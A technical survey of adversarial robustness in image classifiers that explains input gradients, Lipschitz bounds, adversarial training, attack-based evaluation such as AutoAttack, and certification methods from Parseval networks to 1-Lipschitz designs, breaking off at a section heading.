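# Adversarial robustness, Lipschitz continuity and input gradients in image classifiers

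## Small perturbations, input gradients and Lipschitz constants

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". It is adversarially robust if no small, deliberately chosen change to an image changes the class it returns. Ordinary networks are far from robust. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When an attacker may shift every colour value by about 3% of its range, a change that people hardly notice, its accuracy falls to zero. Images altered to cause such errors are called adversarial examples, and researchers have known of them in deep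 networks since 2013. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

Whether a small perturbation can change an image's predicted class depends on how quickly the network's output changes with the pixel values. The input gradient measures this rate of change at one image, and the Lipschitz constant bounds it over a region.

### Scores, margins and the size of a change

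A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. (Robustness researchers often call each of these values a pixel.) The network turns these values into ten scores, or logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. To change the prediction, an attacker has to push that margin below zero.

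Two measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 size is the straight-line length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual CIFAR-10 tests allow an l-infinity size of up to 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image, or an l2 size of up to 0.5. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives an l2 size of 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit, whereas a perturbation within the l2 limit can change a few values by much more than 8/255.

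In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define an adversarial example as a valid image that is within the allowed distance of a correctly classified image but that the classifier puts in a different class. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class.

### The input gradient and the Lipschitz constant

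An input gradient is a list of 3,072 derivatives, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which an output changes as that pixel's value increases. The gradient depends on the choice of output, which could be the score of a class or the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

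The two gradients can behave very differently. Writing *p* for a class's probability and *z* for its score, a formula that Croce and Hein give can be rearranged as

gradient of the loss = sum over the wrong classes *i* of *p*ᵢ × (gradient of *z*ᵢ − gradient of the correct class's score).

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every *p*ᵢ in that sum is close to zero, and the loss gradient nearly vanishes however steep the scores are. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network in which floating-point arithmetic rounded almost all of the loss gradient to exactly zero, so a standard attack failed. They divided all the scores by a constant, which changes no decision, and the attack began to work. Score gradients have a different weakness, because adding the same function of the image to all ten scores changes every score gradient but no probability or decision.

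Dividing an image's margin by the size of the margin's gradient gives a measure of its robustness. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) shows why this ratio is the natural quantity for a two-class network built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, and as long as a perturbation stays within one linear piece, the distance to the decision boundary is exactly this ratio. An image is therefore easy to attack when its margin is small or its gradient is large.

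The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change beyond that piece, where the gradient at the image gives no guarantee. It is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A global constant applies to all inputs, while a local one applies only within a ball around one image. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation smaller than the margin at the image divided by L can change the predicted class.

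For a smooth function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant over a convex region, such as a ball, equals the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in that region. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends this result to functions with kinks and several outputs. The dual norm of the gradient is the most that a perturbation of size one can change the output of a linear function. Under an l-infinity limit, the most effective perturbation moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction that increases the output, so the dual norm is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute derivatives. Under an l2 limit, the most effective perturbation points along the gradient, and the dual norm is the gradient's ordinary length.

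Computing the gradient at one input takes a single backward pass through the network. Finding the largest gradient in a region is much harder. Jordan and Dimakis proved, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the l1 or l-infinity Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Their exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

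### Why many tiny changes add up

Most of the problem with small perturbations already appears in the simplest case, a linear score (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). If a score multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same at every image. Its Lipschitz constant for l-infinity changes is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72.

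An attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises each pixel that has a positive weight and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight. Each pixel changes the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but the changes all have the same sign and add up to 0.96.

If every pixel value changes by the same amount, 8/255, but a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the contributions cancel. The typical change in the output is then √3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. The deliberate change is 55 times as effective as the random one, a ratio equal to the square root of 3,072. For a common larger image format with 150,528 values, the ratio would be 388. A classifier with a margin of 0.5 would practically never err under random noise, but the attack would always succeed.

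This is why adding random noise to the training images is a poor defence against attacks of the same size. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their original network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of equal size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training a network of the same kind on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Real networks are not linear, and researchers still dispute how much of their fragility the linear argument explains. But many small contributions do add up in this way wherever a network is close to linear over the size of the perturbation.

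### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its correct class, *δ* the perturbation, *ε* the budget, *L* the loss and *θ* the network's weights. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the images the attacker produces.

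Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss here. For l-infinity perturbations it runs as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative.
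4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed further than *ε* from its original value, or outside the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train on the result.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of full size *ε* without the random start, and it is optimal for the linear score above.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps of 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unperturbed images. To check whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, they restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that similar attacks will not do much better, but isolated,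 far worse points could still exist. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that because the attack may fall short of the true maximum, adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and provides no guarantee.

### Measuring robustness from above and below

Experimenters report robust accuracy as the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A better attack may find errors that this one missed, so the reported share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

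Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make that bound tighter and less dependent on the tester's skill. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of score differences that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published networks and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another network had 89.48% robust accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone and 0% against the ensemble.

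Collapses of that kind usually point to gradient masking, in which the gradients at the data are small or misleading even though adversarial examples lie nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes the gradient in such cases as not usefully aligned with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Gradient masking can arise in training or from the design of a defence, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists non-differentiable steps and randomness among the causes.

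AutoAttack remains the standard test, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms, but it can be wrong too. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of defences that clean up images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), because those defences hide gradients useful to the attack.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of answer within the stated distance. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because some images without a proof may also be safe, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bounds can be close. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested at a distance of 0.3, AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96% and formal verification gave a lower bound of 93.32%. The gap is often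 much wider on harder image sets.

### Three meanings of "smooth"

Papers on robustness often say that robust networks are smoother. The word covers three properties:

- A *small gradient* is short: the output changes slowly around the image.
- *Low curvature* means that the gradient changes little from one point to the next.
- A *clean-looking gradient* shows little pixel noise when someone displays it as a picture.

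The linear score above shows that the gradient's length, the curvature and the gradient's appearance as an image are separate properties. The score has zero curvature because its gradient is the same everywhere. If the signs of its weights follow no pattern, the gradient looks like noise. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the gradient ten times as long, but the curvature stays at zero and the image, after the usual brightness adjustment, does not change.

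Trained networks show the same independence. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) trained one network design in several ways on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR. They measured the l2 length of the loss gradient and a normalised curvature, which is the gradient's rate of change divided by the gradient's length.

| Training method | Average gradient length | Average normalised curvature |
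|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 8.9 | 89 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 |

The low-curvature design cut curvature by about three-quarters but slightly lengthened the gradient. Gradient-norm regularisation, which adds the length of the gradient at unperturbed images to the training loss, more than halved that length and, less expectedly, reduced curvature too. Curvature also indicates how far from an image its gradient remains reliable. At a curvature of 271, an l2 step of 0.004 may be enough to change the gradient by as much as its own length; at 64, the corresponding step is about four times as long.

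A classifier's predictions can be stable even when its input gradients are not. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes gradient saliency maps sparser and more stable under input noise, but can make them match changes in the network's output less well.

### The question, and four accounts of it

The min-max objective requires correct classification near each training image, but it has no term for the input gradient. Adversarially trained networks nevertheless have smaller and more stable input gradients, as the table shows. People can also often recognise parts of the object in these gradients, a property known as perceptual alignment. Researchers have offered four explanations for these effects.

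- **Lipschitz guarantees.** A large margin together with a small Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples, so a network whose gradients are short throughout a neighbourhood is robust there by proof.
- **A hidden gradient penalty.** For small budgets the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus *ε* times the dual norm of the loss gradient, so adversarial training shortens gradients as if the trainer had asked for it.
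- **Robust features.** Standard networks rely partly on patterns that predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and robust training pushes them towards sturdier patterns, which people can also see.
- **Insensitivity off the data manifold.** Natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional set within the space of all pixel combinations, and Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that robust networks respond less to changes that leave this set than to changes within it, so that their gradients come to resemble changes to a natural image.

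The Lipschitz and penalty accounts concern small gradients and do not by themselves predict what a gradient will look like. The feature and manifold accounts mainly concern gradients that look clean. Curvature determines how large a perturbation the penalty account can cover, because its approximation holds only while the gradient stays nearly constant across the perturbation budget.

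## The first robustness guarantees from Lipschitz bounds

Between 2013 and 2018, several groups tried to prove that classifiers were robust, while most of the field only tested them. Testing had a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a classifier's scores can change, so if the bound is small enough relative to the margin, no attack of a given size can change the prediction. The hard part was computing a bound small enough to be useful.

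### Multiplying the layers' bounds

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described adversarial examples in deep networks and also proposed a way to rule them out. The proposal starts from the fact that each layer of a network acts on the output of the one before. If the first layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most *L*₁, and the second by at most *L*₂, the two together can multiply it by at most *L*₁ × *L*₂. The product of all the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

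The Lipschitz constant of a single layer is fairly easy to bound. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a fixed vector and applies the ReLU. Adding the fixed vector doesn't change the distance between two points, and the ReLU never increases it. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the operator norm of the matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector and equals its largest singular value.

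A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, is also linear before its ReLU, but its full matrix is very large. Szegedy and colleagues avoided writing it out by using the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate multiplication at each spatial frequency. At each frequency, the filters form a small matrix with one row per output channel. The layer's operator norm is the largest operator norm among these matrices.

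They applied the method to AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts photographs from the large ImageNet collection into a thousand classes. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. No single bound exceeds 11, but their product is about 790,000.

A formula that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved five years later turns this number into a certified radius. Suppose the whole list of scores, treated as a vector, moves by at most *L* times the l2 size of the perturbation. The margin shrinks fastest when the predicted class's score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount. Each then moves by *L*/√2 times the size of the perturbation, so the margin shrinks by √2 × *L* times that size. The certified radius is therefore

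margin / (√2 × *L*).

With a margin of 10, AlexNet's radius is about 0.000009. The smallest change an ordinary image file can record is one brightness step in one colour value of one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a perturbation of size 0.0039, more than 400 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Even this figure is too generous, because the product leaves out AlexNet's contrast normalisation and max-pooling. Contrast normalisation divides values by a measure of the activity around them. Szegedy and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant by a negative power of a small number in the layer's denominator. This bound can be large, but they do not include it in their table. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each window of its input. It can increase the distance between two inputs when the windows overlap, as they do in AlexNet, but Szegedy and colleagues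 treat it as if it never does. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that a layer whose inputs each enter up to *n* windows needs an extra factor of √*n*. In AlexNet a single value can fall into four windows, so the factor is 2 for each pooling layer.

Szegedy and colleagues stress that their numbers are upper bounds. A small bound guarantees that no adversarial examples exist, but a large one does not imply that they do, so these results do not show that AlexNet is fragile. The evidence of fragility was the adversarial images the team had already built. They suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound to the training loss, but did not try it.

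### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, took up the idea of controlling every layer during training. They started from the fact that, within a perturbation budget *ε*, the worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most *ε* times the network's Lipschitz constant times the loss function's. For the cross-entropy under l2 perturbations, the loss function's constant is at most √2. They therefore tried to keep the constant of every hidden layer at or below one, so that the product of the layers' constants could not grow with depth.

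For a linear layer they pushed the rows of the weight matrix *W* to have length one and to be perpendicular to each other. All the singular values of such a matrix equal one, provided that it has no more rows than columns. Enforcing the condition exactly after every training step would have been too slow, so they applied a small correction instead:

*W* ← (1 + *β*) *W* − *β* *W* *W*ᵀ *W*.

This changes each singular value *s* to *s* + *β* *s* (1 − *s*²), so values below one grow and values above one shrink. With *β* at 0.0003 for the CIFAR networks, each correction is tiny, but training applies many. In the fully connected network whose weights they plotted, the singular values clustered tightly around one after training.

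A convolution uses each input value several times, so Parseval networks scale its output down to compensate. Residual networks, the standard deep design of the time, add a block's output to its input, and the sum of two branches with Lipschitz constant one can have a constant of two. Parseval networks replace this sum with a weighted average, using learned weights that are non-negative and add up to one.

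Parseval networks were slightly more accurate than ordinary networks on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, at 96.28% against 95.63%. Cisse and colleagues then attacked both with the one-step fast gradient sign method. When the perturbation's norm was 1% of the image's, the Parseval network classified 81.76% of images correctly and the ordinary one 76.62%. At 2.2%, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 69.10% and 67.21%, while an ordinary network with adversarial training reached 84.87%.

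These are modest gains against a weak attack, and the paper reports no certified radii. The method also controls only the Lipschitz constant, but a certified radius is a margin divided by that constant. Halving all the weights and biases in the last layer halves both the constant and every margin, so the radius doesn't change.

### A guarantee from the neighbourhood of one image

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a guarantee that uses only the gradients near one image. They objected to global constants because the ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. A global constant reflects the steepest of those changes, even if it is far from the image.

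Let *x* be the image, *c* the predicted class, *j* some other class, *f*_c and *f*_j their scores, and *δ* a perturbation of size at most *R*. The theorem assumes that the scores have continuous derivatives. The proof runs as follows:

1. Move in a straight line from *x* to *x* + *δ*. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the lead of *c* over *j* changes by the integral, along this line, of the inner product of ∇*f*_c − ∇*f*_j with *δ*.
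2. For *j* to catch up, this change has to cancel the whole initial lead, *f*_c(*x*) − *f*_j(*x*).
3. By Hölder's inequality, the inner product is never larger than the dual norm of the gradient difference times the size of *δ*.
4. Every point on the line lies in the ball of radius *R* around *x*. No gradient difference along the way can therefore exceed the largest one in that ball.
5. The initial lead is thus at most the size of *δ* times that largest gradient difference. Dividing gives the smallest *δ* that could let *j* catch up.

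Applying this to every rival class and taking the worst case gives the certified radius

max over *R* of min { *R*, min over *j* ≠ *c* of [ *f*_c(*x*) − *f*_j(*x*) ] / [ max over *y* in the ball of ‖∇*f*_c(*y*) − ∇*f*_j(*y*)‖ ] }.

Choosing *R* involves a trade-off, because the argument covers only perturbations inside the ball, but a larger ball may contain steeper gradients. Suppose the lead is 2 and the largest gradient difference is 4 within a radius of 0.3, 5 within 0.4 and 10 within 1. The three balls certify radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so the middle one is best. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

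The theorem uses the gradient of the difference between two scores, which Hein and Andriushchenko call the cross-Lipschitz term. If both scores rise steeply but at the same rate, their difference stays the same, so the decision between them doesn't change. Separate bounds on each score's gradient would also have to cover the case where one score rises while the other falls, even if that can't happen.

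Evaluating the formula requires an upper bound on the largest gradient difference in the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one for networks with a single hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU. Each hidden unit's slope rises with its input, so its slopes at the smallest and largest inputs it can receive within the ball are its minimum and maximum. Using the worse of the two in every term gives the bound. The amount of computation grows rapidly with more layers because almost every path through the network must be treated separately, and they certified no deep networks.

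They compared this local bound with a global one on networks with 1,024 hidden units. On MNIST, the radius certified by the global bound averaged between 21% and 69% of the local radius, depending on how they trained the network. On CIFAR-10 it averaged between 13% and 24%, so the local bound gave a nearly eightfold gain at best.

The theorem also suggested what to penalise in training. The Cross-Lipschitz penalty is the average, over the *n* training images and all pairs of the *K* classes, of the squared length of the difference between two score gradients:

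(1 / *nK*²) × sum over images *x*ᵢ and classes *l*, *m* of ‖∇*f*_l(*x*ᵢ) − ∇*f*_m(*x*ᵢ)‖².

The cross-entropy loss already rewards large margins, and adding the penalty also favors small gradient differences, so training favors both parts of the certificate. However, the penalty measures gradients only at the training images, while the certificate depends on the largest gradient difference anywhere in a ball around the input. A low penalty therefore does not prove robustness by itself, and the certificate must still be calculated separately.

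On MNIST, the penalty increased both the certified radii and the size of the perturbations that an attack needed, with similar or better accuracy than weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (switching off random units during training). For one image of a 1, the attack needed a change of l2 size 2.6, compared with 1.1 or 1.2 for the other two methods, and the altered digit looked like something between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10, the certified radii were not significantly better. On German traffic signs, dropout gave better accuracy than the penalty and attacks needed perturbations of similar size, though dropout's certified radii were slightly smaller.

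Hein and Andriushchenko also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, where the penalty doubled or tripled the size of perturbation that the attack needed and slightly reduced accuracy. They had no certificate for this network to compare with the attack's results. The attack relied on a linear approximation of the classifier, so a stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations.

### Training the margin and the bound together

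Lipschitz-margin training returned to the global product, but made it part of the loss. Tsuzuku and colleagues asked for a certified radius of at least *c* at each training image. By their formula, this means that the correct class's score must exceed every other score by at least √2 × *c* × *L*. At each training step, the method

1. computes the ten scores as usual,
2. estimates the current upper bound *L* from the layers,
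3. adds √2 × *c* × *L* to every score except that of the correct class, and
4. computes the ordinary loss from the altered scores.

Suppose the correct class has a score of 8, its closest rival has 5, and *L* is 10. With *c* at 0.2, the rival's score rises by 2.83 to 7.83, so the image still counts as correct. With *c* at 0.3, it rises to 9.24, and training treats the image as misclassified. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by reducing *L*, because *L* is a differentiable function of the weights. If *c* is too high, the loss is lowest for a network that gives every image the same scores.

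The method estimates *L* at every training step, so the estimate must take little computation. It keeps a vector for each linear layer, passes the vector through the layer and back, rescales it, and repeats. This procedure, called power iteration, turns the vector towards the direction that the layer lengthens most. Because the weights change little between training steps, one iteration per step is enough, which adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch. Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, and an underestimate could make a certificate invalid. For the final calculation, Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore add a proven error margin and run 128 random starts, which keeps the chance of an invalid bound below one in a trillion.

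On MNIST, a network with ordinary training had a median certified radius of 0.012. Lipschitz-margin training raised it to 1.02, which is more than the median perturbation of 0.97 that an attack had needed to fool the ordinary network. The guarantee was weaker for l-infinity perturbations, where it translated to a radius of 0.036. A slower method by Kolter and Wong had certified a distance of 0.1 for more than 94% of images on the same network design.

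To see where a certificate becomes weaker, Tsuzuku and colleagues also compared the product bound with estimates of the true global and local Lipschitz constants, and then with the smallest perturbation an attack could find.

| Step from the certificate to the attack | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound to true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global to local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
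| Local constant to smallest attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Each number is the factor by which the radius would grow at that step. The global and local constants are estimates based on the steepest gradients found. In the ordinary network, nearly all the lost radius came from multiplying the layer norms, and moving from a global to a local constant gained only 13%. This casts some doubt on Hein and Andriushchenko's explanation for their eightfold gain. Their global figure was a product of two layer norms, so much of the gain may have come from avoiding that product rather than from using a local constant. The second column is more encouraging, because a network trained against its own product bound ends up with weights for which that bound is nearly tight.

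The method also worked on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. A version with altered layers and a stricter target raised the median certified radius above 0.08, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 86%. Tsuzuku and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's strong l2 attack against the first version and against networks trained by three other methods, one of which penalises the operator norm of each layer directly. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly at each perturbation size.

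| Training method | Unperturbed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |
| Operator-norm penalty | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |

Parseval training did no better than plain weight decay here. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because, unlike Lipschitz-margin training, the other methods do nothing to enlarge the margin and ignore batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel and can undo the penalty's shrinking of the weights. Lipschitz-margin training includes that rescaling in *L*. Its advantage came with a drop of about two percentage points in accuracy on unperturbed images.

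### Why nobody computes the exact constant

The true Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the product, but Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

The proof uses a network whose single output adds up the hidden ReLU units. At any input, each unit is either on or off, and the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. The weights are chosen so that every on-off pattern occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of these vectors. With *n* hidden units there are 2ⁿ subsets, and finding the one with the longest sum is a form of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be NP-hard.

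The Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate in general. Jordan and Dimakis showed this for the l1 and l-infinity constants by relating the task to finding the largest set of unconnected points in a graph. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for three-layer networks, approximating the constant to within any factor is NP-hard for every l-p norm. This is because it is already hard to tell whether the constant is zero, and an estimate correct to within some factor would have to be zero in exactly those cases. These are worst-case results, so the constant may be much easier to approximate for particular networks, or for networks trained to make this easier.

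Scaman and Virmaux also explain why the product overestimates the true constant. It is exact only if, for every pair of consecutive layers, the first maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second stretches most. The ReLUs in between can only switch coordinates on or off, so they can do little to align these directions. If the directions are random and each layer has one dominant direction, every ReLU layer reduces the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the product. Five linear layers have four ReLU layers between them, which makes the product too large by a factor of roughly 100.

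Their improved method, SeqLip, uses this by bounding neighbouring layers in pairs. They tested it on small networks with only two inputs, where a search over a fine grid gives nearly the true constant. For four layers, the product was 33.0, SeqLip gave 21.5, and the grid search gave 6.6. For ten layers, the figures were 19,248, 2,463 and 17.1, so the product was about 1,100 times too large and SeqLip's bound was more than 140 times too large.

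For AlexNet, using different weights from those of Szegedy and colleagues, Scaman and Virmaux got 36 million from the product and 5.5 million from an approximate version of SeqLip. They could not say how much these figures overestimated the true Lipschitz constant, because nobody knew it.

### Estimating the constant from samples

Exact values were out of reach and safe bounds were very loose, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated the local constant statistically, without a guarantee. Their score, CLEVER, uses the same ratio as the Hein–Andriushchenko theorem, a margin divided by the largest gradient of that margin in a ball. It estimates the largest gradient from gradients measured at random points.

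The largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the largest in the ball. CLEVER tries to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In this theory, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end, as expected when the gradients are bounded. For each image and rival class, Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 points from a ball of radius 5 and kept the largest gradient from each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and used its upper end as the local Lipschitz constant.

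This was fast enough for large ImageNet networks, which no certificate of the time could handle. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, the average l2 score was 0.30 for attacks aimed at a random wrong class, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 0.65. The fitted curves passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images.

But CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the perturbation an attack needs, so a score is wrong if an attack succeeds at a smaller distance. Weng and colleagues found such scores for at most 4% of images on two of their three ImageNet networks, and for 15% to 25% of images on the third, Inception-v3, depending on the attacker's target class. They note that these scores were too high by a fairly small amount. CLEVER may therefore still be useful as a rough measure of robustness, but it does not provide a guarantee.

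Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. In his example, an ordinary, fragile network first rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely alters any image, so the network remains as fragile as before. But a rounded value stays constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient is then zero, and CLEVER's estimate implies that no perturbation could change the network's answer.

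Rounding is not Lipschitz continuous, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that are. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz continuous with an enormous constant, but the ramps can be so narrow that random points almost never land on one. The good statistical fit does not rule out this failure, because it describes only the sampled gradients. Goodfellow sums up the objection as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He adds that rounding errors inside a computer can flatten gradients in a similar way without any warning to the user.

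Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who devised CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. They compute gradients as if the step left the image unchanged. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average score for a random target class was 0.36 without any such step, 0.26 with coarser colour levels and 0.28 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated the score. This method does not help with masking that arises unnoticed in training, and the score is still an estimate, not a bound.

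The same paper contains a theorem that shows what the gradient at a single image is worth. For networks with smooth activation functions, let *γ* be the lead over a rival class, *b* the l2 length of that lead's gradient at the image, and *a* the fastest rate at which the gradient changes anywhere in the surrounding ball. A perturbation of size *r* can then reduce the lead by at most *br* + *ar*²/2. Setting this equal to *γ* and solving for *r* gives a certified radius of

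( −*b* + √(*b*² + 2*aγ*) ) / *a*,

as long as this does not exceed the radius of the ball. With a lead of 1 and a gradient of length 2, the radius is 0.5 when the curvature *a* is close to zero, 0.29 when it is 10 and 0.12 when it is 100. A short gradient at the image therefore yields a guarantee only together with a limit on the curvature around it. Weng and colleagues had to estimate that limit by sampling too, and on a small CIFAR-10 network the resulting scores were on average close to those of the original method.

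## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

Bounding an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is difficult, so since about 2019 researchers have increasingly built networks whose constant cannot exceed one. Each prediction from such a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius equal to the logit margin divided by √2, which takes almost no extra computation to find.

Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network, a 56-layer residual network, classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 from a margin of only 0.34.

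### Why orthogonal layers keep the product tight

Orthogonal matrices remove the mismatch between the layers' most stretched directions that makes the product bound loose. A square matrix *W* is orthogonal if *W*ᵀ*W* is the identity matrix *I*, and then

‖*Wx*‖² = *x*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*Wx* = ‖*x*‖²

for every vector *x*. The matrix stretches no direction more than any other, so there is nothing to line up. A chain of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, and its norm is one, exactly as the product of the norms predicts.

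Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value would also make every norm one. But the other singular values would then usually be below one, so each layer would shrink some directions, and the shrinkage compounds with depth. If each of 20 layers shrinks a vector by 10%, only 12% of its length remains. The Lipschitz bound is still valid, but the scores vary little from image to image, so the margins and certified radii are small.

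In a two-class network with one 1-Lipschitz score, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the score falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, which requires an input gradient of length one. Orthogonal layers help because back-propagation multiplies the gradient by their transposes, which are also orthogonal and so preserve its length.

### Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training

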